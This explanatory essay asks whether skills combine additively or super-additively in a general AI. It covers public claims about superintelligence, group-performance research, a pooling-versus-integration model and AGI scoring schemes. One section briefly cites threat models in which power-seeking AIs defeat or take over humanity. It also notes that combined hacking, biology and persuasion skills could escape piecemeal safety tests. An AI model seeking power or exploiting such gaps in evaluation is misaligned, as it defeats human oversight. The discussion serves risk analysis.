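# Do specialised skills add or multiply in a general intelligence? The claim that one AI could match all scientists, strategists and economists together

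## What does the claim say, and what would adding or multiplying skills mean?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the mental work people do, rather than just one kind, such as playing chess. Superintelligence means a system well past that point. Neither term has a settled definition. In the last few years, several people who build AI, and several who warn about it, have compared such systems to groups of people: all the experts in a field, the best minds of every field, or the whole of humanity. The comparison often comes with the idea that many skills in one system would be worth more than the same skills spread over many people or machines.

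That further thought is about how skills combine. It is easy to confuse with claims about how many skills a system has, how many copies of it are running, or how fast it is improving.

### Who has said what

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, defined superintelligence on LinkedIn as "intelligence beyond the sum of all humans" (Smith, 2025, *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*, Fortune). In the same post he predicted "specialized AI savants in every field within five years", which is a rather different idea because each field would have its own expert. By the autumn, on the podcast Moonshots (2025), he was defining superintelligence as intelligence "equal to the sum of everyone", or better. He said that really creative people are experts in one area who look at another and sense that the same mechanism will solve a problem there, and he expected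 that AI would need another algorithmic breakthrough to do this. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, on stage with him, said she agreed with his definition but then gave a different one, better than *any* human, and nobody remarked on the difference.

At Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk gave two separate timelines, saying AI could be smarter than any individual human within the year and smarter than "all of humanity combined" within five years, according to Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026). In July he told The Economist that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years", as quoted by The Indian Express. The Economist's own article, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, uses the plural "systems", so the prediction may be about all the world's AI together rather than a single model.

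Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS in September 2026 that superintelligence would certainly include an AI, or a massive cluster of AIs, "smarter than all of humanity together". The CBS News article, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, also cites a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded. The petition defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Here, "all humans" could mean each human individually or everyone together.

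Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, distinguishes levels more carefully. In "What are AGI and superintelligence?", the fourth chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can learn new skills and carry them into new domains. He writes that no human has this kind of intelligence, and that it is what large collections of top experts "would have if combined". He asks the reader to imagine the ten most capable people they know of combined into one. In his scheme, superintelligence starts above this level, when a system outperforms humanity's collective expertise.

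The best-known phrase of this kind is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, but Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world may limit them. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives the country an illustrative population of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel winner, statesman or technologist.

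Tristan Harris is a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. In his April 2025 TED talk, *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation* (Harris, 2025), he said that "if you make an advance in rocketry, that doesn't advance biotech". He argues that an advance in general intelligence is different because all scientific and technological progress rests on intelligence, so the result is an explosion of progress everywhere. He has often repeated the argument, including in an interview with Chris Williamson (The Singju Post, 2026), where he extended it to military development.

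One popular wording of the claim describes an AI that matches all scientists, strategists and economists *together*. This wording has no clear author and is best treated as a paraphrase of what several people have said. Harris came close in The Diary Of CEO's interview *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), where he imagined the best military planner, an unbeatable business strategist and a superior stock trader, and called AI a "power pump" for economic, scientific and military advantage. On The Great Simplification, in March 2026, he spoke of an AI that could outdo every military strategist on the planet. Neither remark names the three professions together. Peter Diamandis, who hosts Moonshots, asked Schmidt and Li about a world where "the best strategy, science and economic decisions are being made by machines". That covers the same three fields,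 but he was talking about decisions, not about matching whole professions. Urdiales Antelo (2025), in *Tech Titans and Top Execs Unite to Halt the Race*, wrote of "scientists, artists or strategists". In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that models could speed up research in biology, weapons and economics, according to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*.

### Four claims in one

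These statements contain at least four separate claims. A person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

*Coverage* is the claim that one system matches each expert in their own field, doing economics as well as an economist and planning as well as a general. Nate Soares, co-author of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, defined superintelligence in terms of coverage, as being better than the best humans at every mental task, in a debate included in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*. Wang's forecast that AI could become the greatest contributor to progress "across nearly every field", which appears in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, is also mostly about coverage, as is a narrower statement about scientists alone by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman said in November that at the start of 2026 AI was mostly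 not as smart as the smartest scientists, "and now it's mostly smarter than them". Landymore (2026) reported the remark with some derision in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*.

*Volume* is the claim that AI matches the combined output of all the experts, not only the ability of each. The phrase "the sum of all humans" suggests this claim, as does the second half of Amodei's definition, which covers copies and speed. If one copy does an economist's work at ten times an economist's pace, a million copies do ten million economist-years of work in a year, provided that they don't duplicate one another and that there is enough work that doesn't have to wait for the outside world. This calculation doesn't require the copies to be good at anything except economics. Conversely, a single slow copy could have perfect coverage but very little volume.

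*Super-additivity* is the claim that a system with many skills can achieve more than separate systems with the same skills. A test would compare one system that has twenty skills with twenty specialist systems that have one each, matched for quality of skill and total computing time. If the broad system achieved more, the surplus would come from having the skills in one place. One possible source is the ability of Schmidt's creative expert to recognise a mechanism from another field. Aguirre's phrase "if combined" leaves open whether there would be a surplus, since a collection of experts might combine well or badly.

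Harris's rocketry argument need not be a claim of super-additivity. Suppose a better AI model raises the output of each of ten fields by a tenth. Rocketry can't do that, but the total gain is still just the sum of the ten separate gains. Harris describes an ingredient that all fields share. It is a further claim that the fields also help one another, although his word "explosion" suggests that he thinks they do.

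*Compounding* is the claim that capability feeds its own growth over time. I. J. Good was writing about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, and the current version concerns AI that does AI research. In Moonshots (2026), Schmidt described a company with a thousand excellent researchers that switches on perhaps a million research agents, limited only by electricity. He said people in San Francisco expect superintelligence to follow within two to three years, but added that such self-improvement was not happening yet. Amodei, writing two months earlier, thought this self-improvement had already begun, because AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and so speeding up work on the next models. Compounding depends little on breadth, since a system could compound while being good only at AI research, and one with every human skill could go a decade without improving.

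### Adding, multiplying and growing

Suppose an institute keeps a list of open problems. In a year, a system that knows only chemistry solves 10 of them, and a system that knows only statistics solves 6 others. Skills are *additive* if a system that knows both, with as much computing time as the two had between them, solves 16. They are *super-additive* if it solves, say, 20, because four problems on the list needed chemistry and statistics at once. In symbols, with *v* for the number of problems solved, additive means *v*(A and B) = *v*(A) + *v*(B), and super-additive means that the left side is larger. (It can also be smaller. If the two specialists had solved some of the same problems, adding their scores would count those twice.)

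Super-additivity compares a whole with its parts, and doesn't describe a rate of growth. Output is *super-linear* in an input if it grows more than in proportion to that input. For example, if every pair of skills opens up one new problem, five skills make 10 pairs and ten skills make 45, so doubling the skills gives four and a half times as many problems. This example happens to be super-additive too: two systems with five different skills each have 20 pairs between them, while one system with all ten has 45. The extra 25 pairs combine one skill from each system.

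Output is *exponential* in an input if each added unit of input multiplies the output by the same factor. If a system can solve one problem at first and every new skill doubles that number, it can solve 32 problems with five skills and 1,024 with ten. In conversation "exponential" often means only "very fast", and the table shows how much that loose usage can obscure.

| Number of skills | Additive: one problem per skill | Super-linear: one problem per pair of skills | Exponential: doubling with each skill |
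|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |

Combining skills would reach the last column only if practically every possible set of skills had its own problem worth solving, including the set of organic chemistry, naval history and tax law.

People also say that skills *multiply*. Taken literally, this means the result is the product of the skill levels, so skills at levels 3 and 4 yield 12, whereas adding them would yield 7. Multiplication shows why each of these words needs a stated input. If a system has three skills, each at level 2, its result is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

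- Give it a fourth skill at level 2 and the result is 16, then 32 with a fifth. The result is exponential in the *number of skills*.
- Keep three skills and raise each to level 4. The result is 64, eight times as much for twice the level. That is super-linear in the *level of skill* but not exponential, because each further step up in level multiplies the result by less than the step before.
- Run a second copy on separate work and the two together produce 16. The result is linear in the number of *copies*.
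- Leave the system alone for a year and it still produces 8. Over *time*, nothing has happened.

All four answers come from one system and one formula, so the claim that "its capability grows exponentially" is incomplete unless the speaker says what it grows with. Most speakers who specify this mean time. Rafizadeh, for example, writes of "exponential capability gains" in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* and has in mind a system that keeps redesigning itself. That is compounding, which would need its own evidence even if someone had shown that skills multiply.

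### Why it matters for catastrophic risk

People who worry about AI catastrophes rely on different parts of the claim. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) needs only systems that outperform the best humans at *some* set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, argues that AIs no better than skilled humans could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Amodei's country of geniuses has both breadth and numbers, and he thinks it would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to. How skills combine also affects how useful a safety test is. If dangerous skills simply add, an evaluator can measure them one at a time and add up the results. If they are super-additive, a system could look tolerable on separate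 tests of hacking, biology and persuasion but still combine the three to do something that none of the tests covered. If capability compounds, even a thorough test may be out of date within months.

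## How do experts' skills combine on a problem that needs several of them?

Whether hacking, biology and persuasion are more dangerous together than apart depends on the task, and so does how harmless skills combine. Psychologists encountered this decades ago when they asked whether groups outperform individuals. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012) observe in *Group Performance and Leadership* that most people expect additional people to help in solving a problem, but few would say that a larger roped party climbs a mountain faster.

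### Steiner's classes of task

The usual starting point is a classification by the psychologist Ivan Steiner. In *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (1966), Steiner complained that researchers often failed to separate what groups accomplish from what they could accomplish. He wanted to work out what a group could accomplish first, and then how much of that it loses through poor coordination or low motivation. What a group could accomplish depends on how the task combines its members' contributions, and Steiner distinguished five ways a task can combine them.

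Suppose three people working alone would score 2, 5 and 8. On an *additive* task, such as pulling a rope, the group's potential score is the sum, 15. On a *disjunctive* task, the group has to choose one member's answer, so its potential is the best member's score, 8. On a *conjunctive* task, such as climbing an overhang roped together, everyone has to succeed, so the potential is the weakest member's score, 2. On a *compensatory* task, such as guessing an animal's weight, the group averages its members' judgements. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so the average tends to be better than most of the guesses. (The average, best and worst are all cases of the generalised mean.) On a *discretionary* task, the group chooses its own method, and may vote or defer to one person.

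The same group can be very likely or very unlikely to succeed, depending on whether the task needs only one member to succeed (disjunctive) or all of them (conjunctive). Suppose each member has an even chance of succeeding, independently of the others. On a disjunctive task, two members have a 75% chance of success, three have 87.5%, and adding a twenty-first member to a group of twenty makes almost no difference. Jorgensen's dissertation *Group Size* (1973) gives the formula as 1 − *q*ⁿ, where *q* is the chance that one person fails and *n* is the number of people. On a conjunctive task, three members have a 12.5% chance and twenty have less than one in a million.

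The disjunctive formula is a useful check on claims about teamwork because it shows how well a group should do if its members don't help each other at all. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, re-examined an experiment often cited as proof that discussion makes groups better at solving problems. In their models, the groups' advantage comes from ability alone, because a group is more likely than an individual to include someone who can solve the puzzle.

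Steiner's classes are about a group's members, but the claim about AI is about skills. A problem that needs biology, strategy and economics is conjunctive in its skills, because each has to be good enough, but not every member of a team has to be good at all three. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck note that a conjunctive task is less of an obstacle when it is divisible, because members can then take the parts that suit them. In a climbing team, for example, the better climbers can go ahead, fix ropes and help the others up. How well a team of experts does therefore depends a lot on whether they can divide the problem and put the parts back together.

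Real tasks also don't fit neatly into Steiner's five classes. *The Task Space*, a study of 1,231 people working alone or in groups on 20 different tasks, found that groups did anywhere from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual. Describing each task on 24 dimensions predicted these differences significantly better than the traditional typologies did. Steiner's classes are more useful for showing what a group could do in principle than for predicting what a particular group will do.

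### Pooling and integration

In *The Turing Valley*, the economists Ide and Talamàs (2026) give a precise model of how two experts' skills combine. They study how AI affects wages, so their two experts are a human and a machine. But in a revision dated July 2026, they point out that the same mathematics could equally describe two human specialists or two AI models.

Each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1 in each of two fields, and each expert has a level of knowledge in each field on the same scale. An expert working alone solves a problem only if their knowledge is at least equal to its difficulty in both fields, so extra knowledge in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. Nobody can tell how hard a problem is before trying it.

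Two experts can then work together in one of two ways. If they *pool*, each attempts the whole problem and the pair succeeds if either does. If they *integrate*, each contributes what they know, and the pair succeeds if somebody covers each field. The pair's chances of success are:

- Pooling: *F*(*h*) + *F*(*m*) − *F*(*h* ∧ *m*)
- Integration: *F*(*h* ∨ *m*)

Here *h* is the first expert's pair of knowledge levels and *m* is the second's. *F* gives the share of all problems that someone with a given pair of levels could solve, so *F*(*h*) is the share the first expert could solve alone. The symbol ∧ means taking the lower of the two experts' levels in each field, so *F*(*h* ∧ *m*) is the share that both could solve. The formula subtracts this share because adding *F*(*h*) and *F*(*m*) counts it twice. The symbol ∨ means taking the higher level in each field, as if one person had the best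 of both.

Suppose that every combination of difficulties is equally likely, and that two specialists each have a skill level of 0.9 in their own field and 0.2 in the other (levels made up for illustration). Each problem is a point in a square with sides of length 1, with difficulty in science running across and difficulty in economics running up. The scientist solves everything inside a rectangle 0.9 wide and 0.2 high, which is 0.18 of the square. The economist solves everything inside a rectangle 0.2 wide and 0.9 high, also 0.18. The rectangles overlap in a corner of area 0.04, so by pooling they solve 0.18 + 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.32. If they integrate, they solve everything in a square with sides of 0.9, which is 0.81.

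The difference of 0.49 comes from problems that need more science than the economist has and more economics than the scientist has, so neither specialist could solve them alone. Schmidt's creative expert, who brings a mechanism from one field into another, would work on problems like these.

In the January version, Ide and Talamàs call the two arrangements "additive" and "superadditive" communication. By July they had renamed them "no integration" and "perfect integration", which are better names because the older ones can mislead. Pooling gives less than the sum of what the two experts solve separately whenever the problems they can solve overlap, and it resembles Steiner's disjunctive task much more than his additive one. Integration doesn't always beat the sum either. If two experts each have 0.9 in their own field and 0.8 in the other, each solves 0.72 alone, and together they solve 0.80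 by pooling and 0.81 by integration. Integration adds little here because both experts are already good in both fields. If one expert is at least as good as the other in both fields, pooling and integration give the same result.

### Adding more fields

Ide and Talamàs cover only two fields, but the same arithmetic works for any number. With science, strategy and economics, the square becomes a cube. Each of three specialists, with a level of 0.9 in their own field and 0.2 in the other two, solves 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 of the problems alone. All three can solve the same easy corner of 0.008, and each adds 0.028 that the others can't solve, so pooling gives 0.092. Integration gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, the same share that one system with a level of 0.9 in all three fields would solve.

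| Fields each problem needs | One specialist alone | All specialists pooling | Perfect integration, or one system at 0.9 throughout | Ratio of integration to pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.092 | 0.729 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.656 | 27 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.590 | 100 |

The last column is probably the best argument for explosive returns to breadth. Each extra field multiplies the integrated score by 0.9 but each specialist's score by 0.2, which alone would make the ratio grow exponentially, by a factor of 4.5 per field. The ratio grows a little more slowly because each new field also adds a specialist to the pool. For *k* fields, it is 4.5ᵏ ÷ (1 + 3.5*k*). The growth factor is about 2.5 at the first step and 3.6 by the fifth field, and it approaches 4.5 without reaching it.

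A system could be worse than every specialist in their own field and still outperform the group on this sort of problem. With three fields, a level of about 0.45 in each would match the three specialists pooling their skills. On ordinary single-field work, though, the same system would solve only half as much as the relevant specialist.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio of 100 compares a broad system with people who don't talk to each other, or at least can't use each other's partial results. A team that integrates perfectly would solve just as many problems as the broad system, however many fields there are. In the model, suppose the machine improves from 0.2 to 0.5 in its weak field while the human stays at 0.9 there. If the two can only pool, their joint score rises from 0.32 to 0.53. If they integrate perfectly, it stays at 0.81, because the human was already covering that field.

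This also explains the paper's main result about wages. With perfect integration, a machine that catches up in its weak field takes over only problems that the human was helping to solve, so human wages fall. Without integration, it also takes over some problems that would have wasted the human's time, so wages can rise.

Most teams presumably fall somewhere in between. The July version adds θ (theta), the share of joint problems that the team manages to integrate, which runs from 0 for pure pooling to 1 for perfect integration. The pair of specialists then solves 0.32 + 0.49θ. If the same θ applies to every problem that needs more than one specialist, the trio solves 0.092 + 0.637θ. At θ = 0 the single broad system solves 7.9 times as much as the trio. At θ = 0.5 the trio solves 0.41 and the broad system solves 1.8 times as much. At θ = 0.9 the broad system solves only a tenth more, although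 nobody's knowledge has changed.

It isn't safe to assume that people have a low θ or that a machine has a θ of 1 with itself. Human groups do tend to fall short of their potential, and *Enhancing Team Performance*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that newly formed teams generally do worse than even the pooling formula predicts. But a single AI system might also know the science and the economics and fail to combine them. Ide and Talamàs quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in 2026 that AI tools had been really bad at producing partial progress. That matters especially for human–AI teams, because one partner has to hand partial results to the other.

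Even a team with perfect communication takes longer than a single mind with the same skills. In the July version, one expert tries each problem first and passes on the failures, and every attempt takes one unit of time. The first of the two specialists solves 18% of problems and passes on 82%, so the pair makes an average of 1.82 attempts per problem. A single mind with both skills would make one attempt per problem and solve the same 81% as the pair. If the specialists can only pool, passing problems on isn't worthwhile, because the second would solve 17% of the first one's failures, compared with 18% of fresh problems. So a broad system could still have an advantage in cost and speed over a team with perfect communication, but in this example it would be about two to one, far less than a hundred to one.

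Having more specialists can sometimes substitute for integrating their skills. In the Ide and Talamàs model, a second economist with the same knowledge as the first adds nothing, because they fail on the same problems. In Jorgensen's formula, each person's success is partly luck, so extra people keep helping. If a specialist's 0.036 chance of solving a three-field problem were that kind of luck, 36 independent attempts would do about as well as the integrated team. More attempts would not help if the chance is low because the specialist lacks the necessary knowledge. Members of a profession differ from one another, so their case is probably a mixture of the two.

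The near-exponential growth also depends on the assumption that a problem's difficulty in one field is unrelated to its difficulty in another. If hard problems were instead equally hard in every field, each specialist would solve the 20% of problems that are easy in all of them. The pool would solve the same 20%, while integration would solve 90%, so the ratio would stay at 4.5 however many fields were involved. In practice, a problem's difficulties in different fields are probably partly related, and how fast the advantage grows depends on how closely.

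The broad system's overall advantage also depends on how many problems need several fields. Suppose that, of 1,000 problems, 100 need all three fields and 900 need just one. The pooled specialists and the broad system both solve 810 of the single-field problems. Of the other 100, the specialists solve about 9 and the broad system about 73. The totals are 819 and 883, so the broad system solves about eight times as many of the three-field problems but only about 8% more problems overall. If half of the problems needed all three fields, it would solve 64% more overall.

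A simple count may be the wrong measure. If each three-field problem were worth ten ordinary ones, the gain with only 100 of them would be 71%. Someone who thinks the decisive inventions or the worst attacks all lie among the conjunctive problems can reasonably ignore the rest, but that claim about which problems matter needs its own argument.

Finally, the success rates in the table fall as problems require more fields. The ratio rises with each field only because the specialists' rates fall faster than the broad system's. A system at 0.9 in every field solves 90% of one-field problems, 59% of five-field problems and 35% of ten-field problems. From seven fields on, it fails more often than it succeeds. The same multiplication makes economists' O-ring model of production so sensitive to a single bad step.

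### Three things to measure

We can't tell from the model whether one AI would exceed the sum of its skills, but the model narrows the disagreement to quantities that people could measure.

The share of important problems that are conjunctive, meaning that they need several kinds of expertise at once, will differ between fields and purposes. A list of open problems in pure chemistry might contain hardly any, whereas planning a response to a pandemic seems to need several kinds of expertise. A task that looks conjunctive may also divide into parts that need very little joining up afterwards, so specialists could do most of it separately.

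Another is how much people lose when they integrate their work. A team's overall score is not enough to measure this, and in the January version Ide and Talamàs point out that studies of human–AI teams typically report combined performance without separating pooling from integration. To separate them, an experimenter would have to give the same problems to each expert alone, note which ones at least one expert solves, and see how many more the team solves together. If three specialists like those in the example solved 9% of the problems by pooling and 41% as a team, they would have achieved half the possible gain from integration. The experimenter would also need to test a single broad system on the same problems, since its θ is just as uncertain.

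The remaining quantity is how good the system is in each field, and a higher average across fields doesn't always mean it solves more problems. A system with 0.9 in science, 0.9 in strategy and 0.2 in economics solves 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162 of the three-field problems. A system with 0.6 in all three has a lower average but solves more, 0.216. Raising the first system's science from 0.9 to 1 would increase the share it solves only to 0.18, while raising its economics from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the share to 0.324.

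## Can the intelligence of a broad system be measured on one scale?

The knowledge levels between 0 and 1 in those examples were assumptions of the model, and nobody can measure such a number in a real system. People who talk about "the sum of all humans" nevertheless treat intelligence as a quantity that can be added up, like weight or money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he imagined a machine matching the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, in which every intelligent being has a place on one line from less to more intelligent, and they quote Bostrom's passage as an example of it.

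### What happens when you add scores

Most test scores show little more than who did better. Suppose an examiner gives 4 to a system that knows only chemistry, 9 to one that knows only statistics and 16 to one that knows both. Because 16 is more than 4 + 9, the two skills together look worth more than their sum. Another examiner reports the square roots of the same marks, which are 2, 3 and 4. Because 4 is less than 2 + 3, the skills together now look worth less than their sum. Both examiners rank the systems in the same order, and if their marks can show only that order, neither has better grounds for saying how the skills combine.

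Counting something real, such as problems solved, removes part of the difficulty, but the choice of unit still matters. Suppose a vaccine plant makes 100 doses a day. An AI that knows chemistry would double the output, and so would one that knows logistics. An AI that knows both would double it twice, to 400. Each skill alone adds 100 doses and the two together add 300, so the gains are super-additive. If we count doublings instead, each skill adds one and the two together add two, which is exactly additive. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so switching to a logarithmic scale turns multiplication into addition.

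We therefore can't say whether skills add or multiply until we choose which outcome to measure. Here the choice is easy, because patients need doses, so we count doses rather than doublings. For intelligence, it isn't obvious what the equivalent of a dose would be.

If neither skill achieves anything alone but the two together solve a problem, their combined gain exceeds the sum of their separate gains on any scale that ranks success above failure, because the separate gains are both zero. The purely conjunctive problems of the previous section fit this description, so they are better evidence of super-additivity than any composite score.

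Whether growth is exponential also depends on the scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that predictions of an exponential intelligence explosion need a linear ordering of intelligence, because without one intelligence can't grow exponentially. The predictions need more than an ordering, since two scales can rank things in the same order and still disagree about whether growth is exponential. If a factory doubles its output every year, its growth is exponential when measured in doses but linear when measured in doublings.

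### An average over every possible environment

The most ambitious attempt at a single scale is the "universal intelligence" that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, so it could be a maze, a game of chess or a stock market. In symbols:

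Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

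This measure can be used without assuming how skills combine. Each environment adds its own term to the score, and a system with two skills gets a surplus only from environments that reward having both. But adding people's scores together makes no sense. The weights total at most 1, so no agent can score above 1, yet the scores of four people who each scored 0.3 (a made-up figure) would add up to 1.2. One could instead ask how humanity would score as a single agent, which would depend on how well people divide up the work and share what they know.

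The formula does not work as a practical test, because no program can compute *K* for every environment and the weights change with the programming language used to write the descriptions. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also call the definition infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well across so many environments. That objection seems weaker, because a scale can still compare systems when none of them could score near the top.

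### Ten abilities, equally weighted

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the human mind as their yardstick instead. For them, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results and which puts a single general factor above the broad abilities. For each ability they describe tasks that anyone can set and grade, such as naming the shape of a molecule or recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI. These were the scores for two OpenAI models:

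| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Eric Schmidt and Max Tegmark, who have both compared superintelligence to all humans together, co-wrote the paper. Yet its standard is what well-educated individuals can commonly do, and it explicitly excludes an aggregate of everyone's knowledge and skills.

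Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) is more critical, arguing that human psychology supplies the list of abilities but the evaluator still chooses the weights and the rule for combining them. Dropping memory storage from the list would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 63%, and counting it three times would lower the score to under 48%.

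Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting its score on every ability. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower, but this comparison fits poorly with a score that adds the parts up.

### Fourati's stricter averages

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores and changes how they combine. An ordinary average lets a system make up for a terrible memory with excellent mathematics. He replaces it with the generalised mean:

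*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n*]^(1/*p*)

The *s* values are the scores, *n* is their number, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the scores' product. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. For two skills at 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.5, the geometric 0.3 and the harmonic 0.18.

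If every task needed just one ability, and tasks were spread evenly over the ten, the arithmetic mean would be the share of tasks that a system could do. If every task needed all ten abilities, with an independent chance of failing at each, that share would be the product of the scores, and the geometric mean converts that product back to the scale of a single score. The right *p* therefore depends largely on how many tasks need several abilities at once, which nobody can settle by thinking about averages.

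Fourati used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. His results were:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Average over *p* from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

The 16% needs a closer look. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and a product with a zero in it is zero, so its geometric mean should be zero too. Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with a floor of 10⁻⁶, or one millionth. His formula puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where that floor would give about 10%. One gets his 16% only by writing the scores as fractions of 1. (His text, confusingly, describes both models' geometric means as near zero.)

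Recomputing the geometric mean from the published scores, with three different floors, gives this:

| Value used in place of zero | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (Fourati's floor) | 0.2% | 15% | 66 times |
| 0.001 | 3.7% | 31% | 8 times |
| 0.1 (one point out of ten) | 23% | 49% | 2 times |

The result depends mostly on the floor, a constant of 10⁻⁶ that exists to stop the arithmetic from breaking down. Fourati says the floor can be thought of as the smallest competence that a test could detect. But these tests award whole points out of ten, so they could not distinguish an ability of one in a thousand from one of one in a million. By his own interpretation, the floor should be well above 10⁻⁶.

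The last row also bears on his claim that modest improvements in the weakest ability can bring disproportionate gains. He imagines a successor to GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage and everything else unchanged. Its geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%, but the first point of memory storage alone would take it to 49%. The same improvement would raise the arithmetic mean by one point. The geometric mean would jump whichever ability started at zero, though going from no memory to a little may also transform a system.

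He is still right that GPT-5's score falls steeply as the averages get stricter, since the harmonic mean is only about 1% even with a floor of 0.001. The average over *p* also changes less than the geometric mean, rising only from 24% to about 28%. He notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, but this outside check is less convincing because the percentage on any benchmark depends on how hard its designers made it.

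That problem becomes serious when he applies the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks. None of the scores is zero, so the floor doesn't matter, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets 67% on his combined measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has an arithmetic mean of 58% and a geometric mean of 40%. It scored 1% on a set of very hard contest mathematics, and without that benchmark its geometric mean would be 50%. The low score doesn't necessarily mean the model is weak at mathematics, since it got 94% on another mathematics test. The geometric mean treats an unusually hard exam and an unusually weak skill in the same way.

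### Scores for newer models

All of this describes models from 2025 and earlier. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its machine scores from their table. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but would not reach 100%. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives a 50% chance of a score of 95 or more by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*).

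AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists seven test scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. They range from 41.4% on automating workflows to 97.6% on research-level mathematics. Their arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are about 64%, 62% and 60%, so the choice of mean makes little difference when no score is near zero. However, the seven tests don't cover all ten abilities. None of them tests hearing, for instance, and leaving out a system's worst abilities makes it look more even than it is.

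One of the seven scores depends on how the test was set up. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% under the standard test and 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the model was the same in both runs. Anyone who wants to place it on a scale must first decide whether to measure the model alone or the model with its saved reasoning.

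### Is a single scale needed at all?

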